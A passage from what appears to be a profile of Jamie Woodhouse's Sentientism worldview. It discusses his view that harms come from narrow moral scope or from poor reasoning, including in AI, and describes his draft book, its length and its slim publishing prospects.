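He had made the same point about people to Park, saying that the world's problems seem to come either from leaving some beings out of moral consideration or from failures of evidence and reasoning. For example, an AI with accurate beliefs but a narrow moral scope could help a factory farm fit in more hens without giving the hens any weight. An AI that cared about every animal but had false beliefs might move wild deer to a place where they would starve. Either AI could cause this harm without being sentient.

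His two conditions seem necessary but would not be enough. Two people can share his epistemology and moral scope and still disagree about whether scientists may experiment on mice, because Sentientism is neutral between ethical theories. People can live with that disagreement, but an AI that advises a laboratory has to give some answer. Its developers would have to decide what to add to his conditions, and whether to give the AI a moral scope that many of its users reject. Woodhouse would presumably reply that an AI that ignores animals also has a moral scope, and that few people have thought about whether that scope is the right one.

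### The book

By the summer of 2025 Woodhouse had begun a book about worldviews, and Sentientism in particular, provisionally titled *Everything and Everyone*, with help from a group called Worldshapers. In October he had summaries of all the chapters and a draft of the first six, about 50,000 words. He had finished covering epistemology and moral philosophy and was trying to summarise "the whole of science and philosophy of mind" in a single chapter on sentience.

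Woodhouse's outline for the book has six parts, and the drafted chapters seem to cover the first two, on seeing clearly and caring wisely. The other four deal with sentience, obstacles, neighbouring worldviews and how to build a better future. If they ran to a similar length, the book would come to about 150,000 words, which is long for general readers, so he may need to cut it.

By March 2026 some publishers had the proposal. Woodhouse called publishing a tough industry and thought the "odds are low". That seems realistic, because publishers like authors who already have readers, and his following is modest. The project's Twitter account reached 5,000 followers in early 2024, and two years later the podcast still had fewer than 1,000 followers on Spotify. But he has nearly 250 recorded conversations to draw on, and many of his guests have published books and might help to promote his. He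 does not seem to have announced a publisher since.
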